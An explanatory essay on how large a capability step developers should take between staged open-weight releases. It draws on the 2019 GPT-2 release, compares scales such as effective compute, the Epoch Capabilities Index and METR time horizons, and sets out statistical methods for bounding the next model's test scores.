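# How large a capability step to take between staged releases of AI model weights

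## Releasing weights in stages and using one stage to judge the next

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In an open-weight release, a developer offers the weights for public download. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), so the developer cannot take the release back.

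A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company hosting its model can also monitor traffic, limit it and block users, but that a malicious user who runs a model on private hardware escapes the monitoring. The developer can't rely on the refusals it trained into the model either, because fine-tuning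 (further training on a small set of chosen examples) removes them cheaply.

Releasing weights in stages splits an irreversible decision into smaller ones. The developer publishes a weaker model first, watches how people use it for a while, and uses what it learns to decide about a stronger one. A release stage is one publication and the period of observation that follows it. The capability step is the increase in capability from one stage to the next. Small steps keep the evidence relevant, since the next model does much the same things as the last, but they take longer and cost more. If the step is large enough, what the developer learned from the weaker model no longer helps it decide about the stronger one.

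### Stages of size and stages of access

"Staged release" now refers to two practices. A developer can publish the weights of a series of models, each stronger than the one before, or gradually widen access to a single model. The question of step size arises with the first practice.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 post from Mira Murati's AI company, describes widening access to one model. A limited group first queries the model through an API, a connection to the company's servers. The general public then gets access, still under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers retrain the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights on its machines and can still cut customers off. The company may publish the weights at the end, or never. Early access is partly meant to help defenders. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding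 software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare before the public had it. Casper and colleagues discuss more exotic arrangements, such as keeping some of a model's layers on a server while the user runs the rest. Nobody yet understands well how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

The two practices produce different evidence. When access widens, the model stays the same, so what the developer learned early on about its abilities still holds, but the conditions of use change. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial would leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse. The trial will reveal some of the misuse, but a person planning something serious has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded.

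When a developer releases a series of models, people use each one under the conditions the developer needs to learn about, with no provider monitoring them. But each model is weaker than the one being considered for release, and the developer cannot undo a release. If the 355-million-parameter version of a model turns out to be harmful, the developer can cancel the larger versions but cannot recall the one already released. Staging by size limits the damage from a wrong guess to what one step can cause, which is why the size of the step matters.

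A developer can combine the two, and OpenAI did so in the case that gave staged release its name.

### The GPT-2 release of 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was concerned that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May and began to speak of a "staged release", in which progressively larger versions would lead up to the full one. OpenAI said this would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each release before the next.

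The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 came out in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

| Parameters | Published | Increase over previous stage | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – | not in the survey |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 2.9x | 6.07 |
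| 774 million | August 2019 | 2.2x | 6.72 |
| 1,558 million | November 2019 | 2.0x | 6.91 |

Over nine months, the largest published model grew 12.6-fold in three steps, each a two- to threefold increase. OpenAI's early posts give 117, 345 and 762 million parameters for the three smaller models. Parameter count is a rough measure of capability, and a developer today would more likely measure steps in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

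OpenAI had trained all four models before it published the second. In May it released sample outputs from every size, about 250,000 for each model and sampling setting, so that outsiders could study how to detect machine-written text. It also began sharing the two largest models with partners in AI and security research. By August, four research institutions were studying the 774-million-parameter version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University looked at how readily people believe the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon developed probes for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect the output after fine-tuning.

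Some findings from the earlier stages were unfavorable. The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models generated propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI had written in August that a detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to work, and that existing ones reached the low to mid 90s. In November its new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that larger models' outputs were harder to classify and that it expected this to continue.

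OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. The credibility scores in the table barely differed between the two largest models, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to publish.

### Whether one GPT-2 stage predicted the next

The credibility scores come from work later published as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, and a short script removed stray advertisements and unfinished sentences. Nobody picked out the better stories, so the scores reflect what a cheap, automated disinformation campaign might achieve. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how credible, believable, accurate and clear it was. Brundage worked at OpenAI, a possible conflict of interest because the result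 favoured release.

The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reports a clear difference between readers' ratings of the 355-million and 774-million models (p below 0.001), but no significant difference between the 774-million and full models (p = 0.96). With samples of this size, the test reaches significance only if the two distributions differ by about 13 percentage points somewhere along the scale, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

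A forecaster in 2019 who had seen only the first two scores, 6.07 and 6.72, could have predicted about 7.3 for the full model by assuming that each doubling of size adds the same amount, or about 7.9 by assuming that each extra parameter does. Readers gave it 6.91. Both forecasts were too high, which is the safer error for anyone worried about misuse, but two scores are not enough to ensure that a forecast will err in that direction. The forecasts were also 0.6 points apart, too far to support a confident decision when the last step added only 0.19.

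OpenAI never had to make such a forecast, and it could not have made one for the earlier steps because the survey took place on 16 and 17 October, when three of the four models were already public. In May the company had only a general judgement that the 345-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest model and substantially less risky than the largest. It added that many others could already train something similar. That point concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can do without it, and does not depend on anything learned from the first stage.

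If anything, the evidence in August favoured caution. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, and it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

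The GPT-2 stages were orderly and gave outside researchers time to work, but they are weak evidence on whether results from one model can stand in for results from the next. The most useful findings about the full model came from people who had it. The series also stopped just where prediction would have become hard. Kreps and McCain, writing later for Brookings, described OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, as "orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-2". Nobody had tried to use two- or threefold increases in model size to predict what would happen across a gap that large.

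### What the inference has to carry

A developer that relies on stages starts from two kinds of fact about model *n*: how it scored on tests and what people have been seen doing with it. It wants to put an upper limit on the harm from publishing model *n*+1. Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

*harm from model n+1 ≤ harm seen from model n + harm from model n that nobody noticed + (steepest rise in harm per unit of capability × capability step)*

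Only the harm seen comes straight from observation, and for GPT-2 it was close to zero.

A lack of observed harm after a release is strong evidence of safety only if monitoring would probably have caught serious misuse. Casper and colleagues stress that no one can monitor open-weight models centrally, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that people are seriously misusing model *n*. An observation period with no detected misuse lowers that estimate only to about 15% if monitoring would catch such misuse 30% of the time, but to about 2% if monitoring would catch it 90% of the time. Özcan and colleagues note that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety, and that people may discover a dangerous threshold only after a publicly released model has crossed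 it.

The steepest rise in harm is even harder to estimate, because no stage measures it. Harm may stay flat over a wide range of capability and then climb quickly once a model can complete some dangerous task from start to finish. One would expect to see no harm at 124, 355 and 774 million parameters whether text generators of this kind were harmless at any size or began to cause serious harm at 2 billion. This uncertainty matters less when the step is smaller, because the unknown rate is multiplied by the size of the step.

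The calculation also assumes that conditions don't change between stages, but they may. Defenders can improve their systems while model *n* is the strongest one available, which would make the estimate too high. Attackers can use the same months to build tools around model *n* that will work immediately with model *n*+1, which would make the estimate too low.

### Models that exist and models that do not

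How much the developer has to guess depends on whether it has already trained model *n*+1.

If the developer has already trained the next model, it can run the dangerous-capability tests on that model, fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and let outside experts try to misuse it. This measures the capability step, with some error because testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do. The earlier stage is still useful for learning what tests can't measure, chiefly what large numbers of strangers will do with the weights. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI expected systems like GPT-2 to serve as writing assistants, dialogue agents, translators and speech recognisers. In July an outside project, DeepTabNine, used GPT-2 to build a code autocompleter, which was not on OpenAI's list. That use was harmless, but malicious uses can also surprise a developer, and the people behind them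 have less reason to announce them.

If model *n*+1 does not exist yet, the developer must also forecast what it will be able to do, because a developer planning a series of releases has to choose the size of a training run before it sees the result. A run that overshoots leaves the developer with an expensive model that it cannot publish, perhaps after promising customers that it would. The developer should therefore use the forecast to decide what to train and what to announce, and test the trained model before deciding whether to publish it.

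When OpenAI began releasing GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it already had the models it would release later. This makes the release a less useful precedent than its fame suggests for a company that trains each model only after releasing the last.

Three quantities constrain the size of the step in either case. Extrapolation error is the gap between what the developer predicts from earlier models and what the new model does. The safety buffer is the distance the developer keeps between a model's tested capability and the danger level, the point at which publishing the weights would create unacceptable risk. It has to be large enough to cover any capability that the tests missed or that other people add after publication. The burden of each stage, in testing, waiting and delayed benefits, pushes the other way, towards fewer, larger steps.

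Suppose the danger level on a test is 60 points, the current public model scores 40, and the developer has chosen a buffer of 8 points. A finished model may then score up to 52, a step of 12 points. If the model is still being planned, and forecasts at that distance are known to miss by as much as 6 points, the developer can aim no higher than 46. Allowing for forecast error therefore halves the step to 6 points.

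The release of GPT-2 in 2019 also showed the drawbacks of staging. Each step took about three months. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was still holding back. OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field an example of the whole staged release process. Thinking Machines concludes that stages have to move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

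### What would justify moving on

Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described it as the company's first foundation model, so there was no earlier stage to learn from. The company in effect used other developers' open-weight models as model *n*. It compared Inkling with them, including after fine-tuning that removed Inkling's refusals, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

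Comparing a new model with public models of similar strength is a reasonable approach for a developer behind the frontier, and Thinking Machines did not present Inkling as the strongest model available. The leading developer can't use this approach because no public model is similarly strong. Thinking Machines expects its own assessment to change as its models get closer to the frontier. Its general rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and to use what it learns from each release to guide the next.

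The rule does not specify how much evidence is enough. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what a developer would need to see before opening the next stage, how much allowance to make for doubt, or which changes in capability should prompt a pause, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in the industry either, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say how much of either it would take.

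## Choosing the scale on which a step is measured

A promise to release models in steps of no more than 4x means little until the developer names the scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, gives an example of progress in which training compute (the arithmetic operations in a training run) and the efficiency of the methods each triple. If both happen in a year, a 4x step in raw compute takes about 15 months, while a 4x step in effective compute, which counts both gains, takes less than 8. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of software task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a 4x step on that scale takes about 7 months. On a test marked out of 100, a model that scores 40 cannot take a 4x step, because the maximum is only 2.5 times its score.

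| Scale | Unit of a step | Known before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Factor | Yes | Leaves out better methods and data |
| Effective compute | Factor | Only as a forecast | Changes with the reference test |
| General capability index | Points | Only as a forecast | Averages over very different abilities |
| Task length | Factor | Only as a forecast | Covers mostly software work |
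| Tests in one dangerous domain | Points or success rate | Only as a forecast | Informative over a narrow range |

### From raw compute to effective compute

Raw compute is the easiest of these to work with, because the developer chooses it in advance and can count it exactly. But it measures an input to training, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount. A company could hold compute constant, improve its data and training methods, and release a much stronger model while reporting a step of 1x.

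Effective compute is an attempt to fix this. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an effective compute increase of K as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would have given the baseline model. A pretrained model has been through the first and largest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) defines the term more loosely, as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it.

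Google roughly equates a 6x increase in effective compute with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is about what one would expect, because training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. If a developer increases both in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4. Doubling the parameters, as in the last GPT-2 step, would therefore take 4x the compute if the data also doubled, and quadrupling both would take 16x.

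To calculate effective compute, the developer takes several models made by the old method with different amounts of compute and plots their scores on a test. It fits a curve through them, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the new model's score, and divides by the compute of the current release:

*K = compute the old method would need to match the new model ÷ compute of the current release*

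Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Model | Compute (arbitrary units) | Coding test | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, small | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Old method, medium | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Old method, large (current release) | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| New model | 200 | 56 | 36 |

On the coding test, every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points under the old method. The new model scores 6 points more than the current release. The old method would need 10^(6/10), or about 4, times the compute to gain those 6 points, so the step is 4x. A factor of 2 comes from doubling the raw compute, and the other factor of 2 comes from better methods.

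The new model is also 6 points better at biology, where the old method gains only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The old method would therefore need 10^(6/5), or about 16, times the compute to match it. A developer that measured the step on coding would report 4x, even though the step in biology was about 16x.

The flatter biology curve also magnifies errors in the score. If the new model's score could be off by a point either way, the coding step is between 3.2x and 5x, but the biology step is between 10x and 25x.

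### Where effective compute breaks down

The measured step still depends on the choice of reference tests when the developer averages several. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its danger levels, such as coding and science. In the invented example, an equal-weighted average of the two tests gives a step of 6.3x, which does not describe the result on either test well.

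The calculation also relies on extrapolation, because the current release is often the largest model the developer has made by the old method. The figures of 400 and 1,600 units in the example come from extending the curve past its last measured point. If the old method would have levelled off at 55 on the coding test, no amount of compute would have raised its score to 56, and K has no finite value.

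Training after pretraining causes a different problem. Developers now put a great deal of effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, studied whether AI progress had sped up and found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, a test whose set-up had not been a focus of reinforcement learning, although it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison. A pretraining curve shows the gains from more pretraining compute, and there is no particular reason why a point on it should match a model that has improved a lot at mathematics and a little at everything else.

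The curve also does not account for computing at run time. A model does much better on hard problems when it writes out its reasoning before answering, even though its weights and training compute are unchanged. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* restricted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to short answers without written reasoning, and estimated that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 150 minutes. The estimate fell to 19 minutes after the analysis added ten hypothetical sets of longer tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all. Faisal reports that the same model, when allowed to reason, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The ratio of task lengths with and without reasoning is therefore somewhere between 16 and 126, though this is only a rough guide because the task sets differ. Whoever downloads a model's weights decides how much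 run-time computing to pay for.

Raw compute understates the capability of models made by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The small model can match much larger ones on the kinds of task those outputs cover, after a training run that used a fraction of the compute. Effective compute captures this improvement because it is based on performance, but the result will be high on tests close to the teacher's examples and much lower on others.

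Anthropic acknowledged most of this. It called the measurement of effective compute "an open research question" and said it might replace the concept with another metric. It counted improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and surrounding software in six-month blocks of calendar time rather than in effective compute, because it had no metric to estimate their effect more precisely. Google did the same with three-month blocks.

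Estimates of how fast effective compute grows have been just as unsettled. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reports that Anthropic's October 2024 policy put the average increase between 2018 and 2024 at roughly 35x per year. The 2026 policy uses 3x growth in compute and 3x in efficiency, or 9x per year, as an illustration rather than a measurement. The choice of rate affects the release schedule, since a 4x step takes under 5 months at 35x per year and nearly 8 months at 9x.

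### A general capability index

An alternative is to ignore what went into a model and score it on as many tests as possible. But once the best models score near 100% on a test, it can't distinguish between them, and older models score near zero on the harder test that replaces it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks this way. If models that do well on benchmark A do poorly on benchmark B, then B is harder, and a good score on it earns a higher rating. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together.

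Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150. As with degrees Celsius, one can subtract two values but not usefully divide them. So a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150, and "a 4x step in ECI" has no meaning.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 2026, their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index.

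How much a 4-point step in ECI changes a benchmark score depends on where the model starts, because Epoch AI converts ECI values into expected scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to each benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano scored 8% with an ECI of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini scored 19% with an ECI of 142.0, according to Epoch AI's data. The score more than doubled over about 3 points on the index. If the slope between those two models is typical, a 4-point step multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 3.5. That would move a model from 2% to 7%, from 50% to 78%, or from 95% to 98.5%. Whether such a step matters for safety depends on the model's starting success rate on the dangerous task.

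Equal steps on the index are not necessarily equal steps in ability either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where the 15-point gaps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because of the assumptions behind the scale. The criticism seems right, and it applies to all test scores. It weakens claims about the shape of progress over ten years more than it weakens comparisons between neighbouring models.

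Analysts can also get different answers from the same index. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's own version of ECI to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If 1.9 is right, a rule that counts post-training gains in six-month blocks now allows more than eleven months of progress at the old rate in each block.

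Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the public one. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these to the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, according to a page of notes headed *Epoch AI*. A developer that states its steps in ECI points should say which version it is using.

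### Task length

METR's time horizon has units that people can picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

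*log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)*

Here *a* reflects the model's ability and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model worked unattended for two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

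It makes sense to express a step on this scale as a factor because, if *b* is the same for every model, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task in the set.

Measuring a step as a multiple of time horizon assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by an equal amount, and it doesn't. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing the difficulty added by each doubling to vary. They found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a 10x step.

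The uncertainty is also large, particularly at the top of the scale. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimates imply a 2.5x step, but the intervals overlap from 5.3 to 20.4 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the task set contained few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that task set.

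Steps between models can be measured more reliably than the models' absolute levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another, but not when a developer compares a model with a danger level fixed in hours. Errors that affect some horizons more than others don't cancel out even in a ratio. For example, when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less.

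METR released a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra and the doubling time of 3.6 months both come from this release. The longer tasks raise the ceiling, but models improving at this rate will reach the new ceiling fairly soon.

### When the scales disagree

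The ranking of two models can depend on the scale. Lee also reports versions of ECI for single subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 2 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points lower in software engineering (164 against 167). Releasing Astra after Fable 5.1 would therefore count as an increase in capability on the general index but a decrease on the software engineering index.

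The discrepancy can be much larger for dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 4 points apart on ECI, a fifth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Suppose two models this far apart attempt a ten-stage cyberattack, and a failure at any stage ends it. If the weaker model succeeds at each stage 70% of the time, it completes about 3% of its attacks. If 4 points multiply the odds of success by 3.5, as in the FrontierMath example, the stronger model succeeds at each stage 89% of the time and completes more than 30% of its attacks.

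The stronger model in this case is only modestly better at each stage, but a release decision depends on how often the whole attack works. A reviewer who saw only the general index would approve the 4-point step as small, and the public would receive a model that completes the attack about eleven times as often. The same could happen in biology, as in the invented example where averaging the two tests hid most of a 16x step.

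General scales can also overstate a step. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that people infer from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on real internal work. At 80% success, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Internal tasks that no model could have completed may account for some of that gap, an objection Naam addresses, but the gap is too large to ignore.

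If the danger in some domain depends on judgement over a long and messy project, a large step on a general capability scale may overstate how much closer a model has come to that danger. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

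### Which scale to use

The developer should measure the step in the domain used to define the danger level. Companies define these levels by domain. Google's 2024 framework has one level for models that can fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations and another for models that significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Even version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied effective compute to automated tests "in risk-relevant domains", not to general performance. Where several domains matter, the developer should measure each separately and base the size of the release on the one closest to its danger level.

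If the current model always fails a domain test and the next one always passes it, the developer learns that the step was large only after building the next model. The developer therefore needs tests of varying difficulty, including some that the current model passes perhaps 20% to 80% of the time, so that both small and large gains show up. Giving partial credit for completing stages of an attack also helps detect these gains.

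General scales then serve as a check on the domain result. If a model gains 8 points on ECI and nothing on the biology tests, the most likely explanations are that the tests have reached their limit or that the testers failed to bring out the model's abilities. They should test again before anyone calls the step small. If the biology score rises sharply while ECI barely changes, the developer should go by the biology score.

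When the next model does not exist yet, the developer has to plan in compute, but it can still use the curve for the domain that matters to convert an allowed capability gain into a compute step. Suppose the developer in the invented example can allow a gain of 3 points in biology. Under the old method, biology scores rise 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so 3 points is a 4x step. On the coding curve, 3 points would be only a 2x step. But the new model took a 16x step in biology on twice the raw compute, so its better methods accounted for a factor of 8. If the developer uses those methods again from the same starting point, it will exceed the 4x limit without adding any compute.

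## Estimating how far test results from smaller models extend

A developer that turns an allowed gain of 3 points in biology into a 4x compute step treats its fitted curve as exact. But scores scatter around the curve, the slope may be wrong when there are only a few models to fit, and the next model always falls outside the range of the data. Before training, the developer therefore needs to estimate both the score the next model will probably get and a score it is very unlikely to exceed. The developer should compare the second estimate with the danger level, because a central estimate is too low about half the time.

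### Fitting a line and bounding the next score

The developer plots its earlier models' scores against the logarithm of training compute, as it does for effective compute, putting equal effort into bringing out what each model can do. If the points lie roughly on a line, the developer fits one and reads off the predicted score at the next model's training compute.

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a university statistics course, gives the standard error of such a prediction:

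s · √(1 + 1/n + (x\* − x̄)²/Sxx)

In this formula, s is the residual error, roughly how far the models typically fall from the line, and n is the number of models. x\* is the next model's log compute, x̄ is the average log compute of the earlier models, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Under the root, the 1 allows for the next model's own scatter and 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term allows for uncertainty about the slope and grows as x\* gets further from x̄. To get an upper bound that should hold for the next model 95% of the time, the developer multiplies the standard error by a factor that depends on n. The factor is 2.35 for five models and falls towards 1.64 as n grows.

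Suppose a developer has five models at log₁₀ compute of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so the newest used 100 times the compute of the oldest. The average is 1 and Sxx is 2.5. The residual error is 4 points. The fitted line is at 40 points for the newest model and rises 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. For a 4x step, x\* is 2.6, the square root is 1.49, and the margin is 2.35 × 4 × 1.49, or about 14 points.

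| Step beyond the newest model | Central estimate | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (same compute, new run) | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| 4x | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| 10x | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| 100x | 60 | 21 | 81 |

Most of the margin is present even at 1x because there are only five models and they scatter around the line, so taking a smaller step removes little of it. With 20 models spread evenly over the same range, the margin falls to 8 points for a 4x step and 10 points for a 100x step. With only three models, at 0, 1 and 2, the margin for a 4x step is 41 points, which makes the bound useless. A developer whose only data are its own three or four public releases is in roughly the same position, and should train a set of small models for the purpose.

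A developer may also be able to use data from other developers' models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted scaling laws to hundreds of open models at once. Each model family gets its own starting level of ability, which reflects how efficiently its makers turn resources into performance, but all families share the same rate of improvement with size and data. A new family then needs only enough results to estimate its starting level. This assumes that the new family improves at the shared rate, which is the assumption a developer with a new training method has most reason to doubt.

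### Why the formula gives the optimistic case

Penn State says the formula can be used only for values "within the scope of the model", and only if the true relationship is a straight line and the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A developer forecasting its next AI model always violates the first condition. The formula accounts for uncertainty about which line is right, but not for the possibility that the true relationship isn't a line.

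Scores on a test marked out of 100 cannot keep rising in a straight line. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Suppose five models with the same spacing as before score 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%. A straight line fits these scores with a residual error of only 1 point, and the formula gives an upper bound of 8.5% for a 4x step. But the scores come from an S-curve on which the odds of success multiply by 7.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, and on that curve the model after a 4x step scores 14%. For a 100x step, the bound is 13% and the true score is 73%.

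The curve in this example is smooth throughout, and a line fitted to the log-odds of success would have found it. But several different curves look alike while scores are low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part of the S-curve. Developers usually face this problem with dangerous tasks, because they want a forecast while their models still mostly fail.

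A curve's close fit to results from existing models is weak evidence that it has the right form. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to results from the first 80,000 steps of a training run and used them to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into the run. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, all the curves fitted the early results well, with R² above 0.9. But the curve based on the model's general prediction error missed the final accuracy by 9 points, while one based on a measure specific to the task missed it by 0.3 points.

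### Why loss is easier to predict than test scores

Scaling laws are best at predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and used the smaller ones to predict the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model, more than ten times beyond the largest scale they had fitted. The prediction was off by 0.47%. Even for loss, accuracy depended on the formula used. Across all their tests of this kind, the average error was 0.50% with their formula and 2.68% with the older, widely used Chinchilla formula.

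Loss changes smoothly because it averages over millions of small predictions, and a slight improvement in any of them lowers it. Most test scores record only whether the final answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability of giving the right answer may rise from 1% to 30% without changing its score, because a wrong answer is still more probable. A little more training can then make the right answer the most probable one. This happens at a different point for each question, so the curve for the whole test depends on its mix of questions.

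Average loss also covers all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns any one skill. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can have the same average loss but differ in what they predict well. The paper compares ways of predicting accuracy on 66 tasks over the last 80% of a training run. The standard S-curves from loss to accuracy were off by 3.6 points on average, even though they used the true future loss. A small neural network that used the loss on individual words and the accuracy so far was off by 2.0 points. A developer could therefore forecast loss perfectly and still be wrong by several points on the test it cares about.

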